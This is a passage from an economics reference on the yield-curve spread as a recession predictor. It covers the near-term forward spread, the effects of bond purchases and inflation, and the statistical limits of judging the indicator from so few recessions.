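People who think the spread's meaning has changed usually point to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases. The Federal Reserve bought nearly $2.4 trillion of Treasury bonds between 2008 and 2014 and another $3 trillion after the pandemic began, according to the Oman Observer's *New economic rules shatter US bonds' crystal ball*. Many were long-term bonds, so the purchases raised their prices and lowered their yields. The curve was therefore already flatter when the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022, and a smaller rise was enough to invert it.

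The effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose the spread would be 0.5 without the purchases, and they lower the ten-year yield by one percentage point. The chance of recession under the New York Fed's formula then rises from 20 to 41 percent. But the purchases would have had to lower the ten-year yield by at least 1.7 points to account for the whole inversion of 2023, when the spread was −1.70. Adding one point to that spread leaves it at −0.70, for which the formula gives 46 percent.

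Bauer and Mertens had doubts about the argument even in 2018, because estimates of how much the purchases lowered yields were very uncertain and because cheap long-term credit can lead to overheating and financial instability, which raise the risk of a later recession. In *Term Premium and Bank Lending* (2023, revised July 2026), Minoiu, Schneider and Wei add that policies that reduce the term premium may discourage bank lending and so offset some of their intended benefit. If that is right, forecasters shouldn't completely ignore the flattening that bond purchases cause.

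Goldman Sachs' *Why this yield curve may not signal a US recession* gives a different reason for the recent inversion. The bank's economists Praveen Korapaty and William Marshall thought investors expected real interest rates to return to their low pre-pandemic levels. That expectation would lower long-term yields even if investors did not expect a recession. Subtracting the term premium would not correct for this, since the low yields came from expected rates.

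### The near-term forward spread

Engstrom and Sharpe avoided most of the problems with long-term yields by leaving those yields out. Their near-term forward spread is the three-month rate that the market implies for six quarters from now, minus today's three-month rate:

near-term forward spread = (7 × y₇ − 6 × y₆) − y₁

Here y₇, y₆ and y₁ are the annual yields on Treasury securities that mature in seven quarters, six quarters and one quarter. The part in brackets comes from comparing a seven-quarter security held to maturity with a six-quarter security whose proceeds go into a three-month bill. The implied rate is the bill rate at which both investments earn the same.

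The table shows one hypothetical case in which investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates from a low level, and another in which they expect it to cut rates from a high level.

| | Rises expected | Cuts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month yield | 0.50 | 5.30 |
| Six-quarter yield | 2.00 | 4.60 |
| Seven-quarter yield | 2.10 | 4.50 |
| Two-year yield | 2.15 | 4.42 |
| Ten-year yield | 2.35 | 3.80 |
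| Implied three-month rate in six quarters | 14.70 − 12.00 = 2.70 | 31.50 − 27.60 = 3.90 |
| **Near-term forward spread** | **2.20** | **−1.40** |
| Ten-year minus three-month | 1.85 | −1.50 |
| Ten-year minus two-year | 0.20 | −0.62 |

All three spreads are negative when investors expect rate cuts, but when they expect rate rises, the ten-year minus two-year spread is close to zero while the other two are wide. An error of 0.01 in the seven-quarter yield changes the result of the calculation by 0.07, so Engstrom and Sharpe took the yields from a smoothed curve.

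They tested the measure with probit models of whether a recession would start within four quarters, fitted to data from 1972 to early 2018. They left out quarters when the economy was already in recession or short-term rates were near zero. Each model included the near-term forward spread and one long-term spread. The figures are the increases in recession probability when a spread falls by one standard deviation. For the near-term forward spread, one standard deviation is about 0.8 points.

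| Competing spread | Effect of near-term forward spread (p-value) | Effect of competing spread (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year minus two-year | 35 points (under 0.01) | 6 points (0.43) |
| Ten-year minus one-year | 32 points (0.04) | 7 points (0.45) |
| Ten-year minus three-month | 26 points (0.18) | 11 points (0.46) |

The near-term forward spread is clearly better at predicting recessions than the ten-year minus two-year spread, but its advantage over the ten-year minus three-month spread is not significant. The near-term and ten-year minus three-month spreads both subtract the same three-month yield, so they move together and their effects are hard to separate in the model. The near-term spread is clearly the better predictor of GDP growth, where the ten-year minus three-month spread added nothing significant.

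Bauer and Mertens tested each measure separately and found AUCs between 0.85 and 0.89, with the ten-year minus three-month spread slightly ahead. That spread was about level with the near-term forward spread when they left out 2009–15, a period of near-zero short-term rates. Past accuracy alone therefore gives a forecaster little reason to prefer one to the other. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, went too far when he said that the short end had "100% of the explanatory power of the yield curve", as BNN Bloomberg's *Powell says look at short-term Treasury yield curve for recession risk* reported.

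The near-term forward spread is easier to interpret, and this helped in early 2022. It rose from about one percentage point in late 2021 to more than two in March 2022 because investors expected the Federal Reserve to start raising rates. Meanwhile, the ten-year minus two-year spread fell to about a quarter of a percentage point, and many commentators worried. Engstrom and Sharpe saw no reason to worry, and no NBER recession followed.

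The near-term forward spread later gave the same false alarm as the ordinary spread. It turned negative around the end of 2022, as the Federal Reserve kept raising rates, and was still negative well into 2024. Because this measure uses no yield beyond two years, its false alarm is strong evidence that bond purchases and the long-term premium were not the main cause.

Investors expected rate cuts, and the Federal Reserve began cutting in September 2024, but the economy was still growing. Engstrom and Sharpe had written in March 2022 that the near-term forward spread could fall for a benign reason, if inflation eased markedly and let the Federal Reserve stop tightening. But they gave no rule for telling a benign fall from one that signals a recession, and forecasters needed such a rule in 2023.

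High inflation can also cause the opposite mistake. ABN AMRO's *Does yield curve inversion mean a recession is coming?* pointed out that investors might expect a recession but not rate cuts, because the Federal Reserve would put inflation first. The near-term forward spread could then stay positive before a recession.

### Real rates and expected inflation

A Chicago Fed study, *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), tried to find out which part of the near-term forward spread predicts recessions. It starts from the policy gap, the difference between the real short-term rate and its long-run level. A positive gap means tight policy. The study then splits the spread into four parts:

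near-term forward spread ≈ policy gap expected in six quarters − policy gap today + expected change in inflation + near-term premium

Suppose the policy gap is 2.0 points today and investors expect it to be 1.0 in six quarters. If they also expect inflation to fall by 0.7 points and the premium is 0.1, the near-term forward spread is 1.0 − 2.0 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −1.6 points.

The parts of the spread cannot be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them with a model of bond yields and inflation fitted to data from 1962 to mid-2022. They then used these estimates to predict whether a recession would occur within a year. A one-point increase in the policy gap raised the probability by 13 percentage points, and an expected one-point fall in inflation raised it by 27. Neither the policy gap expected in six quarters nor the premium had a significant effect.

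The result for today's policy gap supports the tight-policy explanation. If the spread worked only because investors expected rate cuts, the gap they expected in six quarters should also have helped predict recessions. The result for inflation is harder to interpret. Investors may expect inflation to fall because they expect a slump, or because a shortage is ending. The researchers warned that the signal might be weaker if inflation fell because supply chains recovered.

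In June 2022 the model gave almost no chance of a recession within a year. Investors expected inflation to fall, which raised the risk, but monetary policy was still very loose. This combination had not occurred before any recession since the early 1960s. Across 100,000 simulated paths for interest rates and inflation, the recession probability reached 35 percent on average by the end of 2023. In simulations where policy tightened faster and the short-term rate peaked at 5.1 percent, it approached 60 percent.

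The actual short-term rate peaked slightly above 5.1 percent in 2023, so the model would probably have given a false alarm too, though with a lower probability of recession than the New York Fed's 71 percent. Separating real rates from expected inflation explained why the risk was low in 2022, but did much less to explain why no recession came after policy tightened.

### Harvey's doubts

Even Harvey, an early advocate of the spread, didn't expect a recession when the curve inverted. The Capital Spectator's *Is The Yield Curve A Reliable Predictor Of Recession?* reports three reasons he gave in an interview: workers were scarce, the curve was inverted in nominal but not in real terms, and the indicator had become so well known that people were changing their behaviour because of it.

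The point about real terms goes back to the real spread in Harvey's 1988 paper. The real and nominal spreads differ when investors expect inflation to change:

real spread = nominal spread + expected inflation over three months − expected inflation over ten years

If the nominal spread is −0.9 percentage points, and investors expect inflation of 5 percent over the next few months but an average of 2.5 percent over ten years, the real spread is +1.6 points. Savers then expect a higher return after inflation on a long-term bond than on a short-term bill, which in Harvey's theory is not a sign that people fear hard times.

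The argument depends on how quickly investors expect inflation to fall. When the nominal spread was −1.70 in the spring of 2023, the real spread was positive only if they expected inflation over the next three months to exceed the ten-year average by more than 1.7 points. Prices had risen by about 5 percent over the previous year. If investors expected inflation of 5 percent over the next three months and an average of 2.5 percent over ten years, the real spread was +0.8. If they expected 3.5 percent over the three months and the same ten-year average, it was −0.7. Harvey's argument was stronger at the start of the inversion than later, when inflation had fallen and short-term rates were still high.

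In the Chicago Fed's estimates, an expected fall in inflation raised the risk of recession more than an equal rise in the policy gap did. This also counts against Harvey's view, which implies that an inversion caused by falling inflation should be fairly harmless. The events of 2023 and 2024 fit his view better, though they are only one episode.

The spread's popularity as a predictor, which Harvey pointed out, could make a recession more likely or less harmful. Companies that see an inversion may postpone hiring and investment, which slows growth and could bring on the recession they fear. But their caution may also leave them with less debt and fewer surplus workers, so that a slowdown does less harm. Harvey had become less optimistic by March 2024.

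### Two spreads that disagreed in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the ten-year minus two-year spread fell to about 0.20 points, while the ten-year minus three-month spread rose to about 1.0. The two-year yield was therefore about 0.8 points above the three-month yield, so the near-term forward spread was almost certainly positive. If investors expected rates to rise steadily, the rate they expected in six quarters was even higher than the two-year yield.

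The same thing had happened in the spring of 2022. Bauer and Mertens (2022) explained in *Current Recession Risk According to the Yield Curve* that expected policy rates over the next two years affect both the two-year and ten-year yields, so much of their effect cancels out in the ten-year minus two-year spread. That spread mostly reflects what investors expect after those two years. If they expect several rate rises and then little change, it will be close to zero even though they expect no cut soon. The ten-year minus three-month spread still includes the expected rises, which is why Bauer and Mertens preferred it.

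Their models put the chance of a recession in a year's time at 17 percent using the two-year version of the spread and 4 percent using the three-month version. No recession came, so the lower figure was the better forecast. They also thought the brief inversion of the two-year version was unlikely to mean that the three-month version would soon invert, but it inverted about six months later, after the Federal Reserve had raised rates faster than investors expected.

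That is a reason for caution about 2026. Investors already expect higher policy rates, so the ten-year yield may not rise much if the increases happen. Four quarter-point increases, with no change in the ten-year yield, would eliminate a spread of one percentage point. The wide spread in September meant that policy was not yet tight relative to what investors expected, but the spread could still narrow.

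### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The inversion that began in 2022 was a poor test of the competing explanations because each gave a reason to expect a downturn. By 2023 policy looked tight, investors expected rate cuts and banks faced an inverted curve. Supporters of the tight-policy explanation can still argue that the neutral rate had risen, so policy was looser than it looked. To test this, they would need an estimate of the neutral rate that doesn't rely on the economy's continued growth.

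A more useful case would be an inversion caused by a fall in the term premium while the near-term forward spread stayed positive. Engstrom and Sharpe would expect no recession. Minoiu and colleagues' results imply that bank lending would weaken, most of all at banks with little capital. Loan records could show whether lending had weakened, even without a recession.

Asking investors in surveys why they expect rate cuts could help test the expected-slump explanation. Unlike those who expect a slump, investors who expect cuts because inflation is falling should also expect steady employment. Forecasters would have a usable rule for the next inversion if the spread's correct signals came mostly when investors expected unemployment to rise, and its false alarms when they expected only lower inflation. Chinn and Ferrara partly tried this approach by including expected unemployment in a model,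 but the model missed the 2008–09 recession.

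## How much so few recessions can settle

In December 2024, Econbrowser still allowed that the recession signaled by the yield spread might be on its way. Almost two years later, few people could call it merely late. The United States has had too few recessions since the 1960s to tell with much confidence whether the spread has stopped predicting them or just gave an ordinary false signal.

### Thousands of days, eight recessions

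Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, used 15,818 daily values of the spread from January 1962 to November 2021. For each day, they asked whether a recession would begin within the next twelve months. But only eight recessions occurred in those years. Before each one, the correct answer is "yes" for about 264 trading days in a row, and the spread barely changes from one day to the next.

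Ignoring this overlap makes results look far more precise than they are. Lahiri and Yang's main measure was the Kuipers score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and they calculated its standard error as

standard error = √(H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀)

H is the hit rate (0.92), F is the false alarm rate (0.25), n₁ is the number of days with a recession less than a year away (2,104), and n₀ is the number of other days (13,714). The score is 0.67, and the formula, which treats every day as a separate test, gives a standard error of about 0.007.

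Treating each recession as one observation is rougher but fairer. *A tale of two recession-derivative indicators* (Lahiri and Yang, 2023) scored the spread separately around each of the eight recessions, and the twelve-month scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. That much variation implies a standard error of about 0.08 for the average score, roughly eleven times as large as under the previous method.

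The intervals the Federal Reserve published with Miller's results may have the same problem. The AUC for today's spread was 0.86, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 0.90. A standard formula that treats all 567 months as independent gives an interval of almost the same width, although those months include only six recessions.

Some tests do correct for the overlap. Galvão and Owyang (2020), in *Forecasting Low Frequency Macroeconomic Events with High Frequency Data*, found that using weekly instead of monthly values of the spread raised a probit model's skill on the log score from 0.20 to 0.29 across 516 monthly forecasts. The gain was large, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level after a correction for short samples and overlapping errors.

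Foreign data don't solve the problem of having so few recessions. Seven of Chen's eight countries had an inversion in 2022, but they shared a rise in inflation, so their inversions are closer to one event than to seven independent ones.

### What one miss should change

The two calculations that follow are this reference's own. The first estimates how often a recession follows an inversion. It assumes that every inversion has the same chance of leading to a recession, that the outcomes are independent, and that before seeing any data a forecaster considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n inversions, the expected rate is

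expected rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

| Inversions counted | Successes | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 2019 | 8 of 8 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus 2022 | 8 of 9 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus 2022 and 1966 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 |
| All ten, without 2019 | 7 of 9 | 0.73 |
| All ten, with 2019 as a miss | 7 of 10 | 0.67 |

The 2022 miss lowers the estimate by 0.08. The choice of how to count 1966 and the pandemic can lower it by another 0.15. With eight successes in ten, the rate has a 90 percent chance of being between 0.53 and 0.92, a range wider than any of these changes.

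These few events are enough to show that inversions help predict recessions. The longest lead in the record is 17 months. US business cycles since 1945 have lasted 74.5 months on average, so a recession begins in the 17 months after a randomly chosen date at most 23 percent of the time. If inversions were no better than random dates, the chance of eight or more successes in ten would be less than one in 4,000. This calculation does not allow for economists having picked the indicator because it had worked.

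It is much harder to tell whether the relationship has changed. If the true success rate had been 90 percent all along, there would still be a 61 percent chance of at least one miss in nine inversions. Now suppose someone had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the rate had fallen to 50 percent before 2022. A miss is five times as likely at 50 percent as at 90 percent, so they should now raise that chance to 36 percent. If the possible fall dates from before 2019 and the pandemic recession counts as a success, the figure is 24 percent. The miss is therefore a reason to take the sceptics more seriously, but most people who doubted them before should still doubt them.

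Unemployment data give a little support to the idea that the period was unusual. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025), it also gave a false alarm in 2024. Because the rule doesn't use the yield curve, a fault in the curve would not explain that error.

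The second calculation compares a model that gave a 70 percent chance of recession with a forecaster who always says 12 percent. It treats the whole inversion as one event and assumes that both committed to their forecasts beforehand. No recession followed. The model had given that outcome a 30 percent chance and the forecaster 88 percent, so the miss favours the forecaster by 0.88/0.30, or 2.9 to 1. If a recession then occurs to which the model had given 50 percent, it favours the model by 0.50/0.12, or 4.2 to 1, which leaves the model ahead by 1.4 to 1 overall. The model gave only 25 percent for late 1990, and a success at that probability is worth 2.1 to 1, which is too little to offset the miss.

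Counting ten months of the same inversion as ten separate failures would give odds of about 47,000 to 1 against the model. That would greatly overstate the evidence from one bad episode, because the months are not independent, just as the 15,818 days are not.

The penalty also depends on the version of the model. Econbrowser's *The Recession Call Revisited* used the spread and the short-term rate and gave a 79 percent probability of recession in January 2025. The miss counts against that forecast by 4.2 to 1. Econbrowser's *Is a Recession Still Coming?* (2025) used the spread alone and gave 44 percent for March 2025, so the miss counts against it by 1.6 to 1. But Chinn estimated the second model with data through February 2025, so its estimates already reflected most of the miss.

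### Scores, thresholds and deadlines

The choice of score can even change which forecast is judged better. The table applies four scores to the example above, which has one false alarm at a forecast probability of 70 percent and one recession at 50 percent.

| Score | Model | Constant 12% | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.95 | 1.12 | model |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.39 | model |
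| Mean absolute error | 0.60 | 0.50 | constant |
| AUC | 0 | 0.5 | constant |

Published comparisons have the same difficulty. Galvão and Owyang forecast quarters in which GDP would be less than 0.5 percent above its level a year earlier. Four quarters ahead, a model with the spread scored 0.36 on an AUC-based measure, better than the 0.29 for a model with the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index. On the log score, the spread model did worse than a constant forecast and the financial conditions model did slightly better than a constant forecast. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the standard pair of yields did better at three, six and nine months on one measure, but the pair chosen by their algorithm did better at most horizons on AUC.

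A yes-or-no forecast also needs a threshold. This table gives Lahiri and Yang's results for several, using the daily data for 1962–2021.

| Warn when the spread is at or below | Recall: share of days before recessions with a warning | False alarm rate: share of other days with a warning | Precision: share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 14% | 46% |
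| 0.91 | 92% | 25% | 36% |

The threshold that gave the highest Kuipers score was 0.20 in data up to July 1980, but 0.91 in data up to March 2000 and in all longer samples. Under a measure that puts more weight on precision, the best threshold stayed near zero throughout. In an earlier paper, *ROC approach to forecasting recessions using daily yield spreads*, Lahiri and Yang argued that the spread's lost power "can largely be restored" by using the best threshold.

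That defence depends on choosing the threshold after the recessions have happened. A forecaster in 1989 would have used about 0.21, the best value at the time, without knowing that the best value was about to rise. Lahiri and Yang used their approach to forecast an 80 percent probability that a recession would start in early 2023, according to the University at Albany's *Econ Professor Wins Prize for Paper Forecasting Recession*, but none did. Their 0.91 threshold would also have produced a warning in September 2026, when the spread averaged 0.90 and the New York Fed's formula gave a recession probability of only 13 percent.

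The spread's measured accuracy depends as much on the forecast deadline as on the threshold. In *A tale of two recession-derivative indicators*, Lahiri and Yang used the same spread and the same recessions to compare two questions that researchers often treat as interchangeable. One is whether the economy will be in recession exactly h months from now, and the other is whether a recession will start at any time in the next h months. At six months, the spread's AUC was 0.77 for the exact date and 0.90 for the window. At twelve months, the figures were 0.86 and 0.91.

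The wider window doesn't always produce a higher score than the exact date. Before and during the 1973–75 recession, the twelve-month Kuipers score was 0.39 for the exact date but 0.16 for the window. The curve stayed inverted well into that recession, and those later warnings were correct about the date but wrong about a new recession starting. For the 2007–09 recession, the window scored higher, at 0.43 compared with 0.10 for the exact date, though many of the warnings came too early to count under either definition.

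The choice of window affects whether the spread seems to have weakened as a predictor. Lahiri and Yang found a clear deterioration after 1990 with a six-month window, but none with windows of 12 and 18 months. Their data end before the 2022 inversion.

Almost any forecast can succeed if its deadline is long enough. If a recession within four years counted, the 1966 inversion would be a success, because a recession began in January 1970. But up to 64 percent of randomly chosen dates could be followed by the start of a recession within four years, so that success would be little evidence that inversions predict recessions. A forecaster who wants credit for an inversion should choose the deadline when the curve inverts.

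### Why the AUC flatters the spread

Econbrowser's *Disciplining the Debate* (2024) used AUCs to defend the spread while the curve was still inverted, and quoted research ranking the spread as the best available predictor of recessions about a year or more ahead. The spread looks excellent by this measure, with an AUC of 0.913 in Lahiri and Yang's daily data.

The AUC is so high partly because expansions are long. At the 0.91 threshold, the spread gave 3,425 false warnings, but the false alarm rate was only 25 percent because it is measured against all 13,714 days without a recession ahead, many of which were easy to classify. The spread gave only 1,939 correct warnings, so 64 percent of its warnings were wrong, which is a precision of 36 percent.

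The two are linked by the base rate:

precision = H × p / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of days with a recession less than a year away, which was 13.3 percent. With H at 0.92 and F at 0.25, precision is 36 percent. If recessions became half as common and the spread still separated those days from others equally well, the AUC would stay the same but precision would fall to 21 percent.

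The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.585 for the spread and 0.133 for guessing. The spread is clearly useful by this measure too, but it is far from the near-perfect predictor one might infer from an AUC of 0.913. Galvão and Owyang add that a forecaster can sometimes improve the AUC by reporting something other than the true probabilities.

The figure of 64 percent slightly overstates the share of false alarms, because it includes warnings given during recessions that had already begun. Lahiri and Yang still thought that low precision explained why professional forecasters made so little use of the spread. Stekler and Ye, in *Evaluating a Leading Indicator*, offered a similar explanation after finding that the spread predicted every recession but also gave many false signals. Low precision is a good reason not to announce a recession every time the spread is low, but the spread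 is still useful in a probability forecast, since its warnings are right 36 percent of the time, nearly three times the base rate.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

With so few recessions, a useless indicator can have a perfect record by chance. An indicator with an even chance of being right about each of eight recessions has a 1 in 256 chance of being right about all of them. If economists test 100 independent indicators like this, the chance that at least one will have a perfect record is 32 percent, and that one will probably get published. The same problem arises when researchers try different thresholds, windows, maturities and added variables. Together they may try hundreds of combinations, even if each researcher tries only a few.

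Testing a model on data left out of the estimation helps only if those data are really separate from the data used to fit it. A common method, k-fold cross-validation, divides the months into groups and tests the model on each group after fitting it to the others. If the groups are random, March 2008 may be in the test data while February and April 2008 are in the training data, where they in effect reveal the answer for March. Puglia and Tucker (2019), in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, found that preventing such leaks of information lowered the estimated accuracy of recession forecasts.

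Real-time tests go further, but they can't remove the hindsight involved in choosing the model. The equation that Rudebusch and Williams tested dates from 1991, when the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s were already known. A spread that had missed those recessions would not have become a standard predictor.

Forecasts made after a model is published avoid most of this problem. Coe and Vahey carried Rudebusch and Williams's model forward to 2023, which is a better test than fitting any new specification to the same years. Some selection remains, since economists are more likely to retest a model known for its success than one that failed and was forgotten. Billakanti and Shin accepted that the definitive test of their method would be its future performance in real time.

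The spread itself has inverted four times since Estrella and Hardouvelis published their probit model in 1991. Recessions followed the inversions of 2000, 2006 and 2019, but not that of 2022. With the same uniform prior as before, three successes in four give an expected success rate of 0.67. Random dates would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time. Without the 2019 inversion, which preceded the pandemic recession, the record is two in three, and random dates would match or beat that about 13 percent of the time.

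Better evidence will come slowly. The economist Scott Sumner counted 19 US recessions in the first 83 years of the twentieth century but only four since 1983. The yield curve has inverted five times since 1983, about once every nine years. If the curve's true success rate had fallen from 90 to 60 percent, it would take about ten more inversions, on average, to establish the change at odds of 20 to 1. At the recent pace, that would take more than 80 years.
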